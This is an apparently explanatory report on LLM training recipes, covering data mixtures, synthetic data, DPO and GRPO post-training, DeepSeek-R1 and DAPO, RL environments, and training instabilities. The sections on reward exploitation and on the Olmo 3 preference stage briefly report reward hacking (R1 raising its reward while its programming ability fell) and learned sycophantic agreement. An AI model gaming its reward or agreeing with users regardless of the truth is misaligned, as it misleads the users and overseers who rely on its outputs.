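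RegMix, a widely used earlier method, recommended small models with 1 million parameters. Chen and colleagues found that models of that size ranked mixtures unreliably. Their rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was 0.73, compared with about 0.89 or more for small models with at least 15 million parameters. RegMix's public code showed that its own models were closer to 15 million. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes those models as having 1 million "non-embedding" parameters, so the mismatch probably comes from leaving the vocabulary tables out of the count, which also distorted OpenAI's scaling law. Readers who took the paper's number literally would have built a poor test model, a mistake they could have avoided by running the code.

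Short tests can also mislead because a small dataset may repeat many times in a full training run but not in a short one. Zhou and colleagues mixed FineWeb with a collection of Wikipedia articles totaling only 117 million tokens, and looked for the mix with the lowest loss on similar articles. If the Wikipedia articles make up 10% of a 10-billion-token run, the model sees each one 8.6 times on average. In a test one-sixteenth as long, it sees only about half of them. Because the articles are still new text in the short test, the best proportion there is far too high for the full run.

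For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the share of FineWeb that the short test recommended was wrong by 85 percentage points. The error fell to 10 points when Zhou and colleagues also shrank both datasets to one-sixteenth of their size, so that the number of repetitions matched the full run. With a 30-million-parameter model, however, this correction made the prediction from a single short test worse. Four tests of increasing length also gave accurate answers without the correction, but they used 94% as many tokens as the full run. The error is probably smaller in ordinary mixtures, because the scarce collection was unusually small and the researchers measured success only on text like it. In *LinMix* (2026), a newer mixing method, repetition still limits how far a developer can raise the share of any one kind of text.

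Other methods change the mixture during training. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that DoReMi repeatedly measures where a small model lags furthest behind a reference model, uses those gaps to adjust the weight of each kind of text, and averages the weights into one fixed mixture for the large model. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts a different mixture for each stage of training from small models' loss curves. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model and 25 billion tokens, it beat both DoReMi and RegMix across 13 tasks, even with a quarter as many small models as RegMix.

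### Rewriting and ordering text

Several recent models were trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Qin and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to rewrite mathematical web pages by cutting clutter and putting the steps in order without adding facts. Training on the rewritten pages instead of the originals raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 38 to 45. The gains were only 1.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 0.6 points on the overall average.

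Qin and colleagues also varied the share of question-answer text. Early in the second stage of training, coding scores collapsed when that share rose above 30%, possibly because the pool contained too few coding questions. Later, a 70% share worked best, with an overall average of 49.8 compared with 46.9 for a 30% share.

The Olmo team tested each candidate dataset by continuing to train a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text, and usually compared the result with a run on web text alone. For mathematics, the team tried 25 sources in 80 runs and kept five. To make one of the five, a model wrote 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Including the model's solutions, this dataset had 1.14 billion tokens, and it raised the MATH score by 13 points. Four of the five kinds of synthetic text in an Nvidia dataset did worse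 than natural text.

The Olmo team also remade two public datasets because their licenses were too restrictive, using the published rewriting prompts but different models. The remade mathematics dataset raised scores on MATH by 18.5 points, slightly more than the original's 16.0. The remade code dataset raised scores on a coding test by only 5.0 points, about half the original's 10.3, and the team does not explain why. Using two and a half times as much of the remade code brought the gain to 13.5 points, so a team with plenty of text could make up the difference. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (2026) has since compared rewriting prompts, source texts and rewriting models from 135 million to 27 billion parameters, on the grounds that researchers had no clear strategy for choosing among them.

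The order of the training text also matters, though the evidence is thinner. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a 2-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University that cost less than $6,900 in compute. They ran the second phase of training twice on the same text, once in random order and once with the higher-scored pages of each source last. The ordered run averaged 57.2 over 15 tests and the random one 56.0. They warn that the late, high-scored text may overlap with the tests, which would account for part of the gain.

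### Fully open and open-weight models

If public recipes contained everything that matters, fully open models would match open-weight models of the same size and compute. Qin and colleagues tested eight small models on the same 19 tests. The table gives each model's average score with and without MATH.

| Model | Release | Parameters | All 19 tests | Without MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| daVinci-LLM | Fully open | 3 billion | 51.7 | 51.1 |
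| YuLan-Mini | Fully open | 2.4 billion | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| OLMo 2 | Fully open | 7 billion | 42.8 | 44.1 |
| Olmo 3 | Fully open | 7 billion | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | Open-weight | 3 billion | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | Open-weight | 3 billion | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3 | Open-weight | 4 billion | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | Open-weight | 4 billion | 58.6 | 59.1 |

The best fully open models match Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024, and trail its two successors by about seven points. Those successors are somewhat larger than daVinci-LLM. DaVinci-LLM's small lead over Qwen2.5 comes from MATH, where it scored 62.8 against 37.2. Its training data included synthetic problems that a model had built from questions in MATH and GSM8K, so it had trained on similar problems. Qwen3-235B had also rewritten much of daVinci-LLM's scientific text, so some of daVinci-LLM's ability may come from an open-weight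 model and not from the recipe. Alibaba, for its part, does not publish its data, and its models may have trained for longer.

The ranking also depends on which tests researchers use and how they score them. The Allen Institute wrote in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) that its models often matched or beat open-weight ones, including Qwen2.5, with less compute. In Qin's tests, OLMo 2 scored nearly nine points below a Qwen2.5 model less than half its size, mostly because it did poorly on code and mathematics. Olmo 3 made up that deficit about a year later. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OLMo 2 led Qwen2.5 by 0.2 points when Qin and colleagues checked which listed answer each model gave the highest probability, but trailed by 2.9 points when the models had to write out an answer.

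A second comparison gives a similar result. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open 3-billion-parameter model from the chip company AMD as competitive with leading open-weight models of comparable size. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it averaged 55.2, ahead of Llama 3.2 (52.2) but behind a Qwen2.5 model with half as many parameters (60.7). The best fully open model in those tests, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, averaged 65.9 with 3 billion parameters, while Qwen3 averaged 65.3 with 1.7 billion. At this size, developers using public recipes seem to need nearly twice the parameters to match the best open-weight models of the same period. The comparison cannot separate the effects of data, compute and training method.

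### How much the secret mixtures matter

Many people in the field would blame the data, which open-weight developers mostly keep to themselves. Patel and Han make this case in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. The ablations partly support this view, since a better mixture can save two-thirds of the training steps. But that saving is relative to training on the raw pool, which no serious rival would do. A rival would lose only the difference between the secret recipe and the best public one, which none of these experiments measures.

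In Buck and Anders, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that the secret data mixtures are very important. He is considering what an outsider needs to know to reduce the risks of AI. Knowing the percentage of code in a model's training text does little to help predict whether the model will deceive people, but it could still be valuable to a competitor. Shlegeris argues more broadly that AI companies have few big technical secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data, which treats worse data as a handicap. He also notes that open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger models, so their models' scores make their methods look better than they are. His evidence is therefore compatible with the view that data matters a great deal to competitors.

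### Judgment in the recipe

Even teams that published everything relied on judgment at many points. Luo and colleagues tested candidate datasets by continuing to train the same small model on each, then set the final proportions by hand. The Olmo team fixed code at 25% of the mixture during one round of optimization and expected that preferences it had learned on DataComp-LM's web text would carry over to its own. Its optimized web proportions brought no gain in midtraining, so it dropped them there. The team tuned the program that removes test questions by reading what the program flagged, and the first version missed two of the tests entirely.

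Experienced teams also know which measurements to distrust. Small models do no better than chance on many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, so using those tests to compare datasets would show only noise. The Olmo team measured bits per byte instead and dropped some tests, including a yes-or-no test on which models tended to swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. It published these lessons, as Zhou and colleagues published theirs about repetition, so they are no longer tacit, although researchers first had to run misleading experiments to learn them.

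A team can share some of its judgment through a classifier without having to describe it. The Allen Institute released its quality classifier, so any outsider can apply the team's judgment of web pages to a new crawl. But the team chose training examples that suit a general-purpose assistant. A developer who wants a model to be good at something else, such as reading engineering drawings or legal contracts, first has to find good examples and have someone who knows the subject read them.

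## Post-training: ablations and project reports

OpenAI set the pattern for post-training in 2022 with InstructGPT. It fine-tuned the model on example answers that people had written. People then compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which they would prefer. Finally, it used PPO to train the language model to score well on the reward model. In November 2024 the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 project published a simpler sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning without a reward model, and RL on tasks that software can check. This history comes from *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a June 2026 Interconnects interview by Nathan Lambert. Both men had worked on post-training at the institute, which used the same three stages for Olmo 3.

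### How the stages work

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, so it also learns to leave out whatever is missing from them. Human solutions to hard problems, for example, often omit the checking and backtracking that led to them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method of preference tuning, trains the model directly on pairs of answers. For a question *x* with a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻, the loss is

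*L* = −log *σ*(*β* × [*d*(*y*⁺) − *d*(*y*⁻)]), where *d*(*y*) = log *π*(*y*|*x*) − log *π*ᵣ(*y*|*x*).

Here *π* is the probability that the model gives to an answer, *π*ᵣ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. So *d* measures how much likelier an answer has become, and the loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. At the start both values of *d* are zero and the loss is 0.69. *WildTrace* (2026) used *β* = 5 to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. At that value, making the better answer 10% more probable and the worse one 10% less probable cuts the loss to 0.31. A large *β* makes the loss flatten early, which keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

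In the RL stage the model writes several answers to each question and software scores them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's version, gives each answer an advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's score. Training then changes the parameters to increase the sum of *A*ᵢ × log *π*(*y*ᵢ|*x*), an idea called the policy gradient. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. PPO needs another network, usually about as large as the model, to predict scores, and GRPO saves that expense by using the group's average. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, with limits at 1 − *ε*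 and 1 + *ε* times the probability that a token had when the model wrote the answer.

### Repeating a published recipe

Early open projects spent much of their effort working out implementation details that OpenAI had not explained. Huang, Liu and Von Werra's checklist documented such details in OpenAI's first code for training language models on human preferences. A 2024 paper with a nearly identical title, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, listed more than 20 details and used them to reproduce OpenAI's finding that the gains from preference training grow with model size.

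Even a fully documented recipe needs adjusting for a new model. When the institute applied the Tülu 3 recipe to OLMo 2, it kept the order of the stages but had to find new learning rates by trial. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher rates than the Llama 3.1 models for which the institute had written the recipe. For the 32-billion-parameter version the team searched again, testing five DPO learning rates between 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and choosing 2 × 10⁻⁶. Lambert did not mention this work when Timbers asked how the institute had got from Tülu 3 to the post-training of OLMo 2. He answered, "We just applied the recipe." An outside team could run the same search if it knew that one was needed.

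Outsiders have since repeated parts of these recipes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's post-training with the institute's public code. For DPO, it matched the settings and 2,905 steps in a log of the original run. For RL, the institute had not published its logged settings. Its experiment names included learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, but its commands set 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the rerun used the value in the commands. This is a clerical gap that one email to the institute could probably resolve.

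The preference stage of Olmo 3 is less intuitive. For 125,000 of its pairs, the team had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write the better answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one write the worse. *Olmo 3* reports that further supervised training on the better answers alone lowered scores on every task, while DPO on the pairs raised them, so the useful information was apparently in the contrast between the paired answers. The DPO model was also a better starting point for RL.

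*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that this stage also more than doubled the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter model showed sycophantic agreement, the habit of going along with whatever a user believes, and that RL did not undo the increase. Training on the strong-and-weak pairs alone raised the rate more than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. A team that copied the recipe would get this habit along with the gains and would not notice unless it tested for it.

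Most leading developers have dropped DPO. Lambert guesses that it mainly fixes small flaws left by training on other models' answers, which better-funded developers avoid. Timbers suspects that fashion is also part of the reason, since Nvidia reported large gains from an older kind of preference training in one of its 2026 models.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the attempt to match it

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) moved RL to the center of post-training. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by RL alone, with no example answers. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and software checked the final answers. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 itself in four stages:

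1. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, which people and another model had rewritten in a readable style.
2. It ran RL on checkable tasks, with a bonus for reasoning in the right language.
3. It had the resulting model write many more solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained model again on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning.
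4. It ran RL again, adding reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The first stage raised the score on an instruction-following test from 46.6 to 71.7 but cut the AIME score to 59.0. By the end, the instruction-following score was 83.3 and the AIME score was 79.8. The final runs, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU-hours, which cost $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

DeepSeek also described what had failed. Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters wrote longer answers during RL but fell into repetition and hardly improved on AIME. Their small size was probably not the only reason, because a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model pretrained for mathematics later reached 22.3% with RL, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary post-trained version. Scoring each reasoning step failed because steps are hard to define and judge, and because the model learns to exploit the scorer. Tree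 search, used by the Go program AlphaGo, failed because text has far too many possible continuations. DeepSeek added that these failures don't prove the methods can't work. Companies seldom publish such lists, which save competitors months.

The first version of the paper still left out many settings. *DAPO* (March 2025), by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reported that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same base model. The DAPO team suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details, and it added fixes one after another until its model passed DeepSeek's score.

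| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Weight every token equally, not every answer | 42 |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The gain from each fix depends on the order in which the team added them, so the last one is not necessarily the most valuable. The reasons for the fixes are easy to follow once explained. With the usual *ε* of 0.2, for example, a token's probability can rise only from 0.01 to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. The model therefore settles on phrases that were already likely and stops exploring. The DAPO team raised *ε* to 0.28 for the upper limit and kept it at 0.2 for the lower one.

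In an expanded version of its paper, DeepSeek later disclosed that *ε* had been 10 in R1's first RL stage and called the setting crucial. At that value, the same token could rise to 0.11. DeepSeek knew this and could have published it as a single number. The DAPO team worked around the omission by experiment about two months after R1's release, and the result then spread in writing. *WildTrace*, for example, lists clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.272 for its RL on Olmo 3.

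Comparisons of post-training algorithms suffer from unequal tuning, as optimizer comparisons do. DeepSeek found that PPO performed much worse than GRPO when PPO's *λ* setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source code. Raising *λ* to 1.0 nearly closed the gap. In *VAPO* (2025), ordinary PPO scored 5 on AIME 2024, and a version with seven modifications scored 60.

### Forecasting an RL run

RL has become much more expensive. R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, whereas Beam's took about twice the chip time of its pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, wrote that the method was still "more art than science". They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. The share of new problems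 that the model solved followed

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*),

where *C* is compute, *R*₀ the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C*ₘ the compute that brings half the gain, and *B* the steepness. At three times *C*ₘ, a run with *B* = 1 has made 75% of its eventual gain, and a run with *B* = 2 has made 90%. They fitted the formula to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it predicted the second half closely.

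Short tests can mislead a team that can't afford longer ones, because training on small batches looked better early on but levelled off at lower performance. A team can forecast where the curves cross by fitting the formula, but Khatri and colleagues discarded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run as unreliable, and their final comparisons took 16,000 GPU-hours each. At DeepSeek's price per GPU-hour, the whole study would have cost $800,000, though it used newer chips than DeepSeek did. Most universities can't afford to use the method, even though it is public.

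Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time. The reversals barely changed the performance ceiling and mostly made training less efficient. A competitor that misses one detail may therefore lose little if it has the others, which is one reason to doubt that any single trade secret in RL is worth much.

### A fault between two programs

RL for language models usually uses two programs, one that generates answers as fast as possible and one that updates the parameters. Both calculate the same probabilities, but with different routines and limited numerical precision, so their results differ slightly. Clipping depends on the trainer's probability for a token divided by the generator's. Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer, with identical parameters, calculates 0.0125. The ratio is 1.25, above the usual limit of 1.2,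 so if the answer was good, clipping leaves the token out of the update, as if training had already raised its probability enough.

Nothing crashes, and the model still improves, but it stops improving too soon. The Chinese company MiniMax traced the worst of the mismatch to the model's last layer, which turns internal numbers into probabilities for each token in the vocabulary. It fixed the problem by having both programs calculate that layer in 32-bit precision. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, this fix raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs.

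Once they had added their other improvements, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. A team could therefore conclude from a test on a small model that it didn't need the fix. The instruction fits in a sentence, like the one about the laser's capacitor lead, but finding the fault took someone who suspected that an apparently healthy run should have done better.

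### Environments and graders

An RL environment combines tasks, the software in which the model works on them, and a grader. For mathematics, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare answers, though DeepSeek left out proofs because it could not check them reliably. The DAPO team had a language model reword questions so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer was (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new question asked for *a* + *b* + *c*.

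Programming tasks need tests that wrong programs fail. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems, but the organizers' tests were not public, so it had a model write programs that generate test inputs. It then used known correct solutions to throw out faulty tests and kept the tests that known wrong solutions failed.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a public pipeline for building larger software tasks. It starts from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and keeps those that fix a described problem and come with tests. A language model then writes installation instructions for each project. A task counts as valid only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing else breaks. About 21,000 tasks remain, under 5% of the original changes. None of this requires secret knowledge, but each project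 has to install and run correctly, and a company may need to run thousands of copies at once.

Companies can also buy environments. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 young firms selling them. They report that a working copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. In *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects, May 2026), Lambert says he had heard that American companies pay over $10 million for some single environments and hundreds of millions a year in total. The two prices are probably for very different products, and neither comes from the buyers.

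Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese developers and asked whether they bought environments too. They told him that the Chinese data industry was of poor quality and that it was often better to build in-house, so their researchers spend a meaningful part of their time making environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, an American vendor, sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, both of which Lambert had met with, and that such purchases contributed a lot to two of those firms' models. Both accounts could be true if the firms buy some data and build the rest, but Lambert relied on what the developers chose to tell him, and Kourabi and Patel relied on unnamed sources.

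In either case the main obstacle is labor, which money or staff can overcome. Most vendors sell under exclusive contracts, which also keeps some knowledge from spreading. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, a large data contractor, several of Meta's competitors stopped using Scale so that Meta would not see what data they wanted most. Know-how also spreads through vendors. Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and sometimes advises it on how to build environments, and the vendor's employees may later work for someone else.

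### Exploiting the reward

RL trains a model to maximize its score, whether or not the score reflects good work. DeepSeek took several precautions with its reward model for helpfulness. It had an older model judge each training pair four times with the answers in random order, and it kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favor answers for being long. R1 still exploited the reward model, and in one run the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell.

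That pattern is easy to describe and plot, but to choose the second curve, a team must guess in advance which ability the exploit will damage. DeepSeek's remedy was to use preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage. The paper does not derive the 400, and another model would presumably need a different number. DeepSeek regards tasks without a reliable grader, such as writing, as an open problem, so more disclosure would not solve it for competitors.

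### Many goals in one model

Users expect one model to write code, solve equations, use tools and decline dangerous requests. Training a model to do one of these better can make it worse at another. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) say recipes have changed more in the past year than in the previous three years, largely because of this problem.

Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each subject and then merge them into one general model, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities on each answer toward those of the relevant specialist. Xiaomi described the method in January 2026, and by June DeepSeek and Nvidia were using it with more than ten specialists each. Different teams can work on different specialists at the same time, so a company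 can use more people. Lambert says the Allen Institute kept Olmo 3's recipe simple partly because it could not grow its organization in that way.

Nvidia reported that specialist models from very different training pipelines did not merge well, and suspected that their example data had taught them different styles of reasoning. The mismatch arose because teams had developed the models in parallel. Although Nvidia's report was long and detailed, Lambert said that he could not fully make sense of its table of results, and Timbers had to suggest what one of the columns meant. Both did this work for a living, but they lacked some of the knowledge needed to interpret the report.

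Published advice also conflicts. Timbers noted that the reports on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both recommend changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, as RL goes on, but one recommends starting high and the other starting low. Both may be right for their own models, so a third developer might still have to run its own tests.

The case for tacit knowledge is strongest in this part of post-training. Lambert said companies and nonprofits ask him for advice, but he doesn't know what to tell them unless he spends 20 hours a week on the details of their recipe. Few people outside the largest companies have more relevant experience than he does, so general skill is evidently not enough, and much of the knowledge is specific to one team and one model. Timbers has repeatedly seen recipes collapse because a team changed too many things at once. He praised Microsoft's new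 team for choosing a conservative recipe, which is sensible for a group that hasn't yet built up this knowledge.

### Character

Developers also train a model's manner and values, and DeepSeek published some of its choices. R1-Zero tended to reason as "we" or without a pronoun, and DeepSeek trained R1 to say "I" because users found it more engaging. It also asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and reasoning that begins with what the user really needs. People rewrote the first examples, a model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek warned that the vivid style is a product of its engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

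According to Buck Shlegeris and Anders, very little is public about how frontier companies train character, or how they combine safety training with RL for capabilities. Companies have teams doing this work, so they must have written down at least the data and the instructions. Much of the knowledge is therefore recorded but withheld, although judging whether a model's manner is right takes taste that may never be written down. Shlegeris guesses that, for someone trying to make AI safe, working inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He considers alignment training the most important thing that insiders know better than he does.

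## Training logs and case studies of outside teams

In 2021 Meta and BigScience, an international research collaboration, each set out to train a model as large as GPT-3. Neither had done it before, and OpenAI had not released its training software. Meta had released no ordinary model larger than 13 billion parameters, about a thirteenth the size of GPT-3. Both teams published logs of what went wrong.

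### Two attempts to match GPT-3

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs between November 2021 and January 2022, and its on-call engineers kept a 114-page logbook. They copied most of GPT-3's published settings to reduce the risk of trouble. Even so, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loss diverged several times, meaning it shot up and did not come back down.

Two other numbers tended to move at the same time. The activations, the values a layer passes on, jumped in size in the last layer, and the loss scale fell. Meta's software calculated in FP16, a 16-bit number format that cannot hold anything above 65,504 and rounds very small numbers to zero. To keep small values from vanishing, the software multiplied the loss by a scale factor, which it cut whenever a result overflowed. During divergences the factor fell to zero, which suggests that results kept overflowing however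 far the software cut it.

The engineers tried a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scale factor rescued the run only sometimes. A newer version of the training software reduced the pressure on the activations, and a tighter cap on the size of each update also helped early in the run. They settled on returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and continuing with a lower learning rate. The checkpoint had to predate the trouble, and they found that it needed a scale factor of at least 1 and activations that afterward shrank over time instead of growing without limit.

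Anyone can follow that rule, but it does not explain the failure. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the three signs occurred together but did not establish which caused the others, so a reader with a different design could not tell whether the rule applied.

BigScience spent several months on a trial model with 104 billion parameters, which Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls a complete failure because the loss kept diverging. Halving the learning rate let training run longer, but the loss then spiked and took about 2,000 steps to recover. Changing the random seed usually just moved the problem elsewhere.

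Three changes preceded the successful run. The team replaced FP16 with BF16, a format of the same size that is less precise but can hold vastly larger numbers. It added a normalization step right after the vocabulary table, an idea it came across while experimenting with another group's software. It also made the initial weights smaller. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, write that the training software's default size of 0.02 was far too big, and that the trial model could not get past its first few thousand steps until the team noticed. They took a smaller value from Microsoft and Nvidia's paper on MT-NLG:

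*σ* = √(1 / (3*h*)),

where *σ* is the typical size of an initial weight and *h* is the model's width. BLOOM's width was 14,336, which gives 0.0048, a quarter of the default.

The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM then trained smoothly from March 2022. BigScience had changed several things, so nobody can say how much each change helped. Hugging Face gives much of the credit to the number format, while Bekman and Foreman call the initial weights one of the crucial factors.

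Engineers who had trained MT-NLG also told the BLOOM team to avoid FP16, much as experienced builders had helped Collins's laser laboratories. But this advice could be stated in one sentence, and Hugging Face published it. Other faults, some of which made the software hang, appeared only when the team first used all 48 of its machines. The team got access to the right GPUs at the last moment, so it had to find and fix these faults under pressure. Hugging Face calls the two months before launch the hardest part of the project.

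### How loss spikes became a known problem

Google's team saw dozens of loss spikes while training PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model, and never found the cause. Each time, it went back to a checkpoint and skipped the batches of text the model had been training on. Changes to the model itself were a better remedy, but a team can know of a remedy and still not use it, as the Marin project did in a 2025 run.

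Marin, which began at Stanford, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2025. *Training Marin 32B* (2025), on the Google Open Source Blog, recounts how one researcher kept the run going while mostly working on other projects. The loss spiked more often than it had with Marin's earlier 8-billion-parameter model. When the team published the loss curve, some people thought the run was doomed, while others, including some the team trusted, thought the spikes were harmless as long as the loss recovered quickly.

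The team noticed an unusually large update just before every spike. After 56,400 steps it tightened its cap on the gradients used to compute each update, and after 72,200 it began capping the updates too. On a tip from Luca Soldaini, it also skipped the most abnormal updates, as the Allen Institute's OLMo software does. Marin found that these measures reduced the spikes but did not end them. The team also switched off one of the caps by mistake for a few thousand steps, which may have made things worse. Around step 80,000 the loss jumped and settled at a higher level. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal records from an earlier checkpoint helped for a few thousand steps. Switching to the Muon optimizer looked promising until the loss began to climb.

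Then Marin added QK-norm, which changes how the model weights earlier tokens. For each pair of tokens, the model multiplies two lists of numbers, a query and a key, to get a score, then turns the scores into weights using exponentials. If the queries and keys grow during training, a few scores dominate and a small update can change the output drastically. QK-norm limits the scores by rescaling every query and key to a standard size. The team kept the parameters it had already trained and raised the learning rate from zero again. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

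Marin had known about QK-norm all along. The Allen Institute and Google DeepMind had both reported that it helped, but Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial model had trained well without it. The team later called itself "too proud, too foolish" to try it sooner. It had no way to tell whether this model needed QK-norm, and published work did not settle the question, since Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it.

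Marin lost more work to faults in its data than to the spikes. In the final phase of training, with a falling learning rate and better text, the training loss shifted to a new level while the loss on held-out text did not move, which suggested a problem with the order of the data. Marin had been choosing the position of each item with the formula (*a* × *x* + *b*) mod *N*, which avoids storing a shuffled list. If *a* is small, successive items lie close together in the dataset, and a batch can fill up with similar documents. The same phase had accidentally included questions from the GSM8K test. Because they were in a different format from the one Marin's test used, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. The team discarded the whole phase (1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as went into the finished model) and repeated it with a better shuffle and cleaner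 mathematics data. At least two other teams had run into poor shuffling separately, in SmolLM3 and in the comparison between AdamW and Sophia.

Hugging Face's abandoned SmolLM3 run showed less obvious signs of trouble. One cause of its poor scores was that GPUs sharing a layer had initialized their weights from the same random seed, so parts of the layer started out correlated. The loss still fell steadily, but more slowly than it should have. The team found the fault by reviewing its changes since the previous model.

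Another standard remedy, z-loss, acts on the last layer. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the model produces a number *z*ᵢ and gives that token the probability exp(*z*ᵢ) / *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every *z* leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop these numbers from drifting to sizes that low-precision formats handle badly. As Marin explains, z-loss adds a penalty of *α*(log *Z*)², which pulls *Z* back toward 1. Marin sets *α* to 0.0001, so a drift to log *Z* = 10 adds 0.01 to a loss of around 2. By raising the learning rate, researchers have since reproduced in small models the instabilities that QK-norm and z-loss address, so a team can now study both with little compute.

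By 2026 such fixes were part of the design from the start. The American company Arcee used z-loss when training a 400-billion-parameter model, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives limited time and compute as the reason stability was a key concern. Moonshot dealt with growing attention scores in Kimi K2 by shrinking the query and key weights after any update that pushed a score past a threshold, and reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens of training.

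Marin's latest model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists QK-norm, z-loss and a normalization step after the vocabulary table among its components. It sets the size of the initial weights at 0.5/√*h*, compared with about 0.58/√*h* under the formula BLOOM's team borrowed after its failures. Marin first trained four smaller versions, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute of the full run, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). These had abnormal gradients, so Marin added z-loss. Two weeks into the full run, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it was going "almost boringly well". The run finished on November 5, 2026, nearly four weeks early.

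### Broken and slow machines

Hardware fails at a fairly predictable rate, so big clusters break down often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training the largest version of Llama 3, or about one every three hours. The table compares four runs.

| Run | GPUs | Interruptions | Per 100 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2021–22 | 992 | at least 105 in two months | about 64 |
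| BLOOM, 2022 | about 400 | 1–2 a week (GPU failures only) | 13–26 |
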